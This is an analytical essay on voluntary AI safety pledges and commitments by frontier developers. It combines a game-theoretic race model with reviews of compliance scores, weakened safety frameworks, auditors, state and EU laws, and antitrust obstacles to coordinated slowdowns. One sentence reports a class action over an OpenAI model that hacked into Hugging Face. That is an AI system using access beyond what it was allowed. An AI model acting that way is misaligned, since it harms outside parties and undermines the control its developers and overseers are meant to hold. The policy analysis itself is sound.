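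But for that to happen, the rival has to know about the offer before the race and accept or refuse it. In their frameworks, the companies don't ask rivals for anything. OpenAI's clause applies only after another developer has released its model, so OpenAI is less like a pledger than like the developer in the original race model who starts out SAFE and then copies its rival's last move. In a short race, that response comes too late. A rival that uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it would delay the response further.

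OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the rival weakens the threat even more. If safeguards take time, a company that always keeps slightly more of them than its rival will be slightly slower. Staying safer is better for the public than matching the rival's conduct, but the careless rival would still win a winner-takes-all race and would have no reason to change. A clause therefore can't work well both to deter a rival from cutting corners and to limit the harm if it does.

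OpenAI's reason for its clause also differs from the one in Han's race, where a pledger drops its precautions because it would otherwise lose the prize. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model has already made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm than before. This could be true for a particular danger, for example if anyone can already get the same weapon instructions elsewhere. It doesn't apply to an accident with OpenAI's own model, which is just as likely whatever a rival has released.

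Each company also decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short. Suppose six developers all have such a clause, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a given rival has dropped its safeguards. If their mistakes are independent, any one developer has a 23 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake about its five rivals, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is 79 per cent. If a mistaken developer then lowered its own safeguards, the others would have a real reason to follow. OpenAI's requirements to confirm the facts and announce the change would reduce this danger. The danger can't arise in the pledge model, because everyone can see whether a developer has pledged.

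Anthropic's condition for a delay works differently because it doesn't require another company to take part. In the race model, a developer with a large enough lead can wait without losing. If it has 40 steps left and an UNSAFE rival has 75, the rival needs 50 more rounds, so the leader can stop for almost 10 rounds, play SAFE for the remaining 40 and still win. If the two are level, it can't stop without falling behind. The condition therefore allows a delay when the leader would win anyway, but not in a close race, which is the problem that pledges are supposed to solve. Several companies could also each believe that another one was leading, and then none of them would delay.

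### What the model's SAFE leaves out

In the model, a developer is either SAFE or UNSAFE in a given round, and both sides can tell which. Real pledges cover dozens of practices in ambiguous language. Two companies could both truthfully claim to have the "robust internal controls" in the accord, even if one reviews everything its models do and the other reviews a small sample.

This gives companies a way to cheat that earns more than open violation. Suppose skipping a tenth of its precautions gives a developer a tenth of the extra speed and a tenth of the disaster risk. If the full risk is 0.6, the developer would average about 100 a round against a SAFE partner, compared with 61 if it skipped all its precautions and 51 if it kept its pledge. A small breach is also the easiest to defend as a reasonable reading of the text, so it might never trigger a penalty. To prevent this, a pledge would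 have to specify the practices that take the most time, such as a minimum testing period before release, and how outsiders can tell whether a company has followed them.

Companies can also change their pledges. In the evolutionary model, a pledge lasts until the race ends, so a developer that drops its precautions has broken its pledge. A real company can first publish a weaker framework, then drop the same precautions without breaking the new framework. It may have good reasons for the change, since a rule written in 2023 can be useless for an AI system built in 2026.

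A notice period would keep this flexibility and remove much of the advantage of withdrawing. If a developer had to announce its withdrawal one round in advance, its partner could drop its precautions at the same time, and the two would still finish together. At a disaster risk of 0.6, both would then average less than the 51 they earn by keeping the pledge, however late they switched, so a developer would gain from withdrawing only if it could do so without warning.

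## Whether companies keep their pledges

In the pledge model, each developer can see whether its partner has kept the agreement. Researchers who check real companies have to rely mostly on what those companies publish, so they often can't tell whether a company broke a promise or kept it without publishing evidence.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the fifteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 per cent of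 cases; the whole group settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had the least time to comply, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments were closer to the first group's business practices. If so, some companies earned points for things they would have done without a pledge.

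Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 per cent. Eight of the 16 built no models that generate audio or images and mostly got the points anyway, but the other eight still averaged 84 per cent, more than for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another, but the individual scores it describes fit only the lower figure.

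A zero for protecting model weights doesn't show that a company's security is poor. The companies never promised to publish their security measures, and secrecy can be part of good security. Rewards for reporting flaws are easier to judge, because they work only if outsiders know about them. Eight companies also scored zero there, and most of them probably had no such scheme for their AI systems. Public reporting is the easiest to judge, because the companies promised to publish. OpenAI missed two points because the researchers found no adequate account of its leading model's limitations or suitable uses, which they read the commitment as requiring.

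The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Every company got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared information privately with the government. Every company published its models' capabilities, but doing so also helps advertise the models.

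### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether they did. By November 2025 there were twenty signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese companies, had published none. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats two of the eight, IBM and Samsung, as partial cases in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* list. The best-known American developers had all published frameworks.

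The safety frameworks that companies publish are often too vague to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A framework that combined the best practice from each company would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could promise considerably more by adopting one another's best practices.

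These scores measure what companies promise, not what they do, but they show why compliance is hard to judge. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and an outsider can't prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. No company scored above 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, although setting that limit was the central promise made in Seoul.

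The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers conduct as well as promises. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to early June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI was on the border between C and C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Z.ai, one of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul, had still not published a framework.

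The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that companies' official reports are true. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers can modify the models and add their own safety controls. The grades are therefore best read as expert opinion on how safe companies are rather than on whether they kept their pledges, since a company that promised little could keep every promise and still get a failing grade.

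### Pledges that became weaker

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found a similar pattern. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to a little under half.

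Companies didn't make the changes easy to find. When they announced a revision or listed its changes, they clearly identified only 36 per cent of the changes and didn't mention 30 per cent at all. They didn't clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakened or lost commitments, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthened ones. Zhu used language models for much of the coding and no second person judged the cases independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When other models coded a sample, the results changed by several points but the pattern remained.

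Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which replaced its promise to pause, made more changes than any other revision in the study. Zhu counted 56 weakened or lost commitments, 4 strengthened ones and 26 new ones. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that bound it alone, but it did not mention 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

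The index's reviewers objected to the companies' "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore its commitment, but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+ and it still ranked first. A ranking does little harm to any one developer when all the leading ones weaken their pledges, and Anthropic's closest rivals had weakened theirs too. Customers and researchers who disapproved therefore had no obviously stricter competitor to go to.

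xAI gave no explanation for any of the four revisions that Zhu traced. The last of them, in June 2026, weakened or removed 24 commitments and strengthened 10. xAI had by then also stopped answering the institute's survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, though the index faulted it for much else, including having no visible safety team.

In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google made a different kind of pledge, promising not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It withdrew the pledge in February 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, uses the case to argue that companies can withdraw whenever they like and face few immediate repercussions. Some employees had already faced worse repercussions than Google did, because it had dismissed employees who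 protested against an earlier contract with Israel.

OpenAI's dispute was over resources. In July 2023, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that this triggered no accountability mechanism. Both of the team's leaders left the company, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. Without published figures for the team's computing power, outsiders couldn't tell how far OpenAI had fallen short.

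### The penalties companies face

With the usual parameter values, the penalty in the race model must slow a violator by more than a third. If skipping precautions made a company only 10 per cent faster, slowing it by a little over 9 per cent would be enough. Either amount is a lot to expect from the penalties that companies face in practice.

**Reputation.** Critics have used this penalty in all the disputes above. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Five of the nine companies in the index answered its survey, which suggests they care about the result. But public criticism most affects the companies that try hardest to appear responsible, while the penalty in the model slows every violator equally, whether or not the violator cares what others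 think.

Losing customers reduces revenue, but this matters little in a short race unless the developer needs the money to keep going. Customers can also penalise a company for keeping its limits. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract.

**Staff departures** could come closest to the penalty in the evolutionary model, because few people can build frontier AI and a company that loses them slows down, while any rival they join speeds up. But the people who resign over safety are often safety researchers, as at OpenAI, and losing them may weaken a company's precautions without slowing it down. Staff also have to be free to explain why they left, and the index criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a former employee from disparaging the company.

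The Federal Trade Commission could take consumer-protection action over a deceptive pledge, but only if the pledge was specific enough to be false. A promise of "robust internal controls" is probably too vague. A company that publishes a weaker framework before it drops a precaution isn't obviously deceiving anyone, although a company that hid the change might be.

Han and colleagues suggested that ordinary contracts could enforce a pledge. The White House and Seoul commitments aren't contracts between the companies, so one signatory can't sue another for breaking its pledge. A company could write its safety framework into its customer agreements, but a customer's damages would be based on its own loss, which might be far smaller than the advantage the company gained in the race by breaking the framework.

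*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concluded in April 2026 that the only accountability mechanism for these commitments was companies' own reports, which nobody outside the companies verified. By that account, neither consumer-protection law nor contract law had become an effective way to penalize companies for breaking their commitments.

Wildeford also lists negligence law. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what others in the industry do. A precaution that most developers have pledged could become the standard for all developers, including those that never signed. But a court can award damages only after someone has been harmed. In the race model, an unsafe developer already loses everything in a disaster, so damages would add nothing to its loss. They would matter more for accidents that a company survives.

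California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but a fine of that size wouldn't noticeably slow a company that spends billions on computing.

### Who can look inside, and who can publish

Some companies have recently begun to let outsiders see more than they publish. The six signatories of the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire their external auditors. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on board oversight is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

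A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor had tested any controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit arrangements a loophole. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but the terms do give companies a lot of discretion. For instance, the minimum standards for controls that companies must have in place by 31 January are internal.

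Zhu points out that an auditor who compares a company's conduct only with its current framework accepts every earlier weakening of that framework. Frameworks can also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy after the February 2026 version.

Two companies have gone further than the accord requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each with an agreed scope.

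| Who checks | Who can publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors under the accord | Nobody has to, under the reported terms | The reported terms set no limit |
| Six METR staff at Anthropic | METR | Narrow redactions, but it has no veto |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Each assessor | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

To a rival checking whether a company has kept its promise, the auditor's right to publish matters more than its title. METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of the three because Anthropic can't stop a critical report. At OpenAI, much depends on how broadly the company defines confidential information. Delays also matter. In the race model, the honest developer can't win if the penalty starts after about half the race.

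METR now has people inside two leading rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies made a pledge that depended on each other's conduct, they would already have a shared inspector. Both would have to let METR tell each company whether the other had complied, which goes further than publishing a general assessment.

Even an assessor who sees everything a developer sees may not know how its AI was used. The index reports that when journalists asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the company's possible role in a military strike that killed about 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

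### Closer to promises without penalties

Today's pledges are much closer to the version of the model without penalties. In that version, at a disaster risk of 0.6, the population consists of false pledgers more than 95 per cent of the time. Real companies do better than this, but the comparison favours them because a developer in the model makes one burdensome promise, whereas the White House commitments also included easy promises and practices that already suited the companies. The promise to pause would delay a developer the most, and four of the leading companies have weakened it. Some may have had good reasons, but companies that expected no penalty for breaking a burdensome promise would behave in much the same way.

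Better detection alone wouldn't change this. In the model, at the same disaster risk, catching 17 per cent of violators is enough, provided each one then loses speed. In Zhu's study, companies' own accounts clearly identified about 30 per cent of the weakened commitments. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because changes to a published text are far easier to spot than a skipped test. Still, outsiders have learned of several major retreats, and no rival or institution slowed the companies down as a result.

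Some companies now describe a pledge closer to the one in the model. According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Each wants several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on the same terms, which others could verify. Under that condition, no company would have to stop alone. But the proposals don't define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide, so a rival has nothing definite to accept or refuse.

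## Pledges compared with regulation

A government can leave the race alone, penalise every developer that skips precautions, or support pledges and penalise only those who break them. The table shows the average payoff per developer per round under each policy in the race model, for one disaster risk from each zone and the efficient penalty (s_α = 0.3, s_β = 1).

| | Innovation zone (risk 0.2) | Dilemma zone (risk 0.6) | Compliance zone (risk 0.9) |
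|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | UNSAFE, 61.6 | UNSAFE, 30.8 | SAFE, 51 |
| Penalties for every unsafe developer | SAFE, 51 | SAFE, 51 | SAFE, 51 |
| Pledges with penalties | UNSAFE, 61.6 | SAFE, 51 − ε | SAFE, 51 or 51 − ε |

If violators face a penalty, pledges do as well as the better of the other two policies in every zone, except for the setup cost, ε. With pledges but no penalty, developers would earn barely more at a risk of 0.6 than they would with no rules.

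A blanket rule can still do better if pledges are expensive to arrange. If ε is 5, developers with pledges earn 5 less than under a blanket rule at a disaster risk of 0.6, and 10.6 more at a risk of 0.2. If every race had one of these two risks, developers would earn more overall with pledges only if at least about a third of the races were low-risk. This comparison slightly favors the blanket rule because it assumes the rule is free to run.

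### When a disaster hurts other people

All these payoffs belong to the developers, and a disaster costs only the developer that took the risk. Suppose it also costs everyone else an amount E, measured like the payoffs, per developer and per round. Two SAFE developers are then better for society than two UNSAFE ones when

51 > 77(1 − p_r) − E·p_r

or, solving for the risk,

p_r > 26/(77 + E)

With E = 100, society does better with SAFE developers when the disaster risk is above about 0.15. (An unsafe race lasts 67 rounds, so 100 a round adds up to about two thirds of the prize.) But developers compare only their own payoffs, so they pledge only when the risk is above 0.34. At a risk of 0.25, two open risk-takers average 57.8 each and have no reason to sign a pledge. Outsiders lose an average of 25 per risk-taker, so the net benefit to society is 32.8 per developer, compared with 51 if both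 had been SAFE. Neither developer has lied or broken a promise, so the pledge system cannot penalise them.

Counting outsiders' losses from a disaster, E, can reverse the ranking of pledges and blanket rules. Suppose again that every disaster risk from 0 to 0.78 is equally likely and that ε is negligible. With E = 100, society's average payoff is about 8 with no rules, 49 with pledges and 51 with a blanket rule. The two policies tie at E = 77, which is what an UNSAFE developer loses in a disaster when its rival is also UNSAFE, and the blanket rule is better if outsiders would lose more than that. With a setup cost of 5, the policies tie at about E = 29.

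Pledges could work for the public too if developers had to pay for the harm they caused. If each UNSAFE developer bore the expected loss of E·p_r, pledging would spread from a disaster risk of 0.15, exactly where society would want it to. With E = 100, safe conduct would also spread without a pledge above a risk of about 0.41, rather than the current 0.78. Ordinary liability adds nothing to a developer's loss in the model, so developers would have to buy insurance or set money aside before they started. An insurer would then need to estimate the disaster risk, a step that pledges are meant to avoid, though it would at least lose money if its estimate were too low.

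Courts may soon decide how much of this harm developers must pay for. Duball notes that OpenAI faces a class action over one of its models hacking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues for strong legal liability because the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

Han and colleagues partly answer this, because their zones stayed the same when the racers shared the damage. But the racers aren't the public, and sharing the damage brings their interests closer to the public's only if it increases each developer's own risk. If two UNSAFE developers each had their own chance of a disaster, and either disaster ruined both, they would keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)², and pledging would spread once p_r reached 0.19. If they instead shared a single chance of a disaster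 that ruined both, that probability would stay at 1 − p_r and the threshold at 0.34.

A better reply is that the public also gains from faster progress. Suppose outsiders gain 50 per developer per round from a SAFE pair, and 75 from an UNSAFE pair that avoids disaster, because it works 1.5 times as fast. With E = 100, the risk above which safety is better for society then rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Doubling these gains raises this threshold to only 0.23, and no gain can raise it above a third if E is more than 1, because the public, like the developers, gains from speed only if disaster is avoided. The reply is stronger if the public would keep the new technology even after a disaster, for example because other companies could continue to supply it. A gain of about 68 per developer per round from a SAFE pair would then close the gap by raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.34.

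Much of the gap between what developers and the public want comes from counting payoffs per round. In a race that happens only once, developers already have reason to pledge at almost any disaster risk, so the public would rarely want a pledge when developers wouldn't. Their interests conflict most when developers release a stream of products, each of which could do serious damage to outsiders.

### Do pledges delay legislation?

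The first practical argument for pledges is speed. The White House accord's first deadlines fall about three months after the companies signed it. Legislation is slower, even when fairly uncontroversial. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that American agencies announced in April 2014 that competition law needn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress took another 20 months to enact a similar protection.

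Companies can also correct a pledge more easily than a legislature can correct a law. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law whose full reviews sometimes take more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects. He sees pledges as a way to try out a practice before making it compulsory. Airlines, for instance, adopted safety standards voluntarily, and regulators later built on them.

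That took decades, and Wildeford doubts that AI will allow as much time. Industries have also usually learned from accidents that they survived. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse in Austin killed 78 people in 1911. An AI catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear might leave no survivors to pass such a law.

Pledges could also make laws less likely by letting politicians claim that companies have already dealt with the problem. In September 2026, a group of US senators was negotiating a bill that would have gone much further than any pledge. They discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported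 that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models.

The accord can't have caused the bipartisan Senate talks to stall, because they had stalled before the companies signed it on 29 September. Early that morning, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had described a Congress without consensus and a president opposed to regulation. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose.

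There is slightly better evidence that pledges displaced regulation inside the White House. In July, the administration was negotiating voluntary standards with the leading developers and considering an independent regulator to vet AI models, according to press reports collected in Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The September accord contained a pledge but no regulator. However, the administration may have preferred pledges all along, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was still considering whether to turn the accord into law.

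A pledge that does some good can still do harm overall if it makes a law less likely. Suppose a pledge makes a fifth of all races safe, while a law would make all of them safe and has a 50 per cent chance of passing. If the pledge doesn't affect that chance, it raises the expected share of safe races from 50 to 60 per cent. If it lowers the chance below 37.5 per cent, the expected share is lower than it would be without the pledge. A weakly enforced pledge is therefore most valuable where a law is unlikely anyway, which was roughly the situation in Washington in September.

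A law also covers developers that refuse to sign a pledge. In the model, pledgers threaten to race against such developers, but real signatories haven't, so a company that doesn't sign can benefit from its rivals' caution. American law is similarly limited abroad, since it can keep a foreign developer's product out of the United States but can't easily slow the developer's work elsewhere.

### Laws that build on pledges

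Outside Washington, pledges have sometimes led to laws. Several developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily when California and the European Union made similar documents part of their rules. The table compares three laws or codes with an international agreement that Britain has proposed.

| | What companies can choose | What the law adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
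| EU code of practice | Whether to sign the code | Duties for every provider, signed or not, with fines | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | What their framework promises | A duty to publish and follow it, with fines | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | What their framework promises | Similar duties, and a state office to oversee them | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
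| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Nothing yet | Proposed |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both are still subject to the Act. For the most capable models, the safety and security chapter requires a company to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, as the Seoul commitments did.

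The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the race model, 3 per cent of an UNSAFE developer's market income is at most 0.07 a round, while the prize is worth up to 150. The European Commission can also restrict an AI model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. This power is much closer to the race model's speed penalty, though it would slow a company's sales more than its research.

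Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as in the pledge model, the penalty depends on what the developer agreed to do. A large developer must publish a safety framework but largely decides for itself what the framework promises, and the state can fine it for breaking those promises. A developer that wants to take risks openly can't refuse to publish a framework, but it can write an undemanding one. The law may even encourage this, since a company that promises less has fewer promises to break.

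SB 53 also addresses companies quietly weakening their promises. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Even with the law in force, Anthropic didn't mention many of the changes that Zhu found in its policy in February 2026, although some may not have been material. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and they can sometimes see a skipped precaution that no outsider would notice.

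New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's fines, these are too small to slow a leading developer. The reports could matter more than the fines, because a pledge among rivals works only if somebody finds out about violations in time.

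None of these laws makes a company's promise depend on its rivals' promises, though a law that binds all the rivals doesn't need to. Congress could override the state laws, however, and the Senate draft would have done so, according to Stan. If Congress replaced them with a weaker federal law, companies might no longer face an existing penalty for breaking their pledges.

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach developers that no single country's law can. For it to work like a pledge in the model, each country's promise would also have to depend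 on the others', and breaking a promise would have to carry some consequence.

The compact is a clearer case of a pledge coming before a law than the White House accord is. *Business Quarter* reported in December 2026 that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wanted international principles first and a dedicated British AI bill later. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. Waiting makes sense if British rules alone would mainly push developers elsewhere, but if the G20 can't agree, Britain could end up with neither international principles nor its own AI law.

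### Competition law

A law that supports pledges may also have to protect companies from competition law. When rivals agree to slow down, customers get fewer new products, which is the kind of outcome competition law exists to prevent. In the United States, courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, including many agreements to limit output, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Just Security warns that a coordinated delay might fall into the stricter category and that public safety is a weak defence even under the more lenient test.

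In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

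AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit filed in September 2026, before the White House accord. The suit alleges that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. A private plaintiff who wins an American antitrust case can recover three times its losses.

In the pledge model, ε includes such costs. If each developer expected to lose a tenth of its winnings to legal trouble, the threshold for pledging would rise from 0.34 to 0.40, or to 0.47 if the trouble started with the negotiations.

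Negotiations do seem to be risky. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. Because of antitrust concerns, they hadn't discussed how to stop it. If companies won't discuss how to stop a shared threat from outside, they will find it even harder to discuss slowing each other down.

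Competition law could also remove the penalty for breaking a pledge. Han and colleagues expect ordinary contracts to enforce pledges, but courts generally won't enforce an agreement that competition law forbids. A company could then break its promise to delay and argue in its defence that the agreement was illegal. The problem is worst for promises about speed, which matter most in the race. Companies can hire auditors, by contrast, without agreeing to anything that looks like a cartel.

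In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an exemption. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes it as a narrow safe harbour for sharing information about threats and coordinating defences, with an emphasis on China. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would also let companies agree to delay the development, training or release of AI if they did so solely to reduce certain security risks, including help with building weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down.

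Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before the delay, identifying the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address that risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a less careful foreign developer catch up.

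The exemption would suit the pledge model in some respects. It would lower ε, and companies could act quickly because they only have to give notice. A clause that made a violator pause its own work would probably count as a limit on development, so the exemption might cover that penalty. It is less likely to cover others. For example, signatories who jointly refused to share safety research with a violator could appear to be boycotting it, which the bill's protection for sharing information doesn't permit. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders might not learn what the companies had agreed.

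The Just Security article supports the bill, which its writers helped to shape through the Law Reform Institute. They concede that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from working together. Critics are more suspicious of the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

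The companies later asked for more than the bill offered. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. By calling this "moat-digging", the administration implied that the leading companies wanted to protect their position. The pledge model can't show whether that is true, because its developers start in equal positions and can't use an agreement to keep newcomers out. In reality, a leading company could want a slowdown both because it fears a disaster and because a slowdown would preserve its lead.

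Congress came close to a narrower exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published competition experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

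Guidance from the agencies would be quicker than legislation, and it could fill the gap they left when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Companies can ask the agencies about a particular plan, but according to Just Security, an answer often takes months. In the race model, those months could be a large part of the race. But guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

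Companies may already have more freedom to cooperate on safety than this debate implies. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law offers several ways to do so. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standard-setting organisation. Such routes are probably adequate for shared tests and research, but agreeing to delay a model carries more legal risk.

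Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, because developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to keep AI safe on their own. Regulation would also avoid the antitrust problem, because if a law requires every developer to finish the same tests before release, the companies can all wait without making an agreement with one another.
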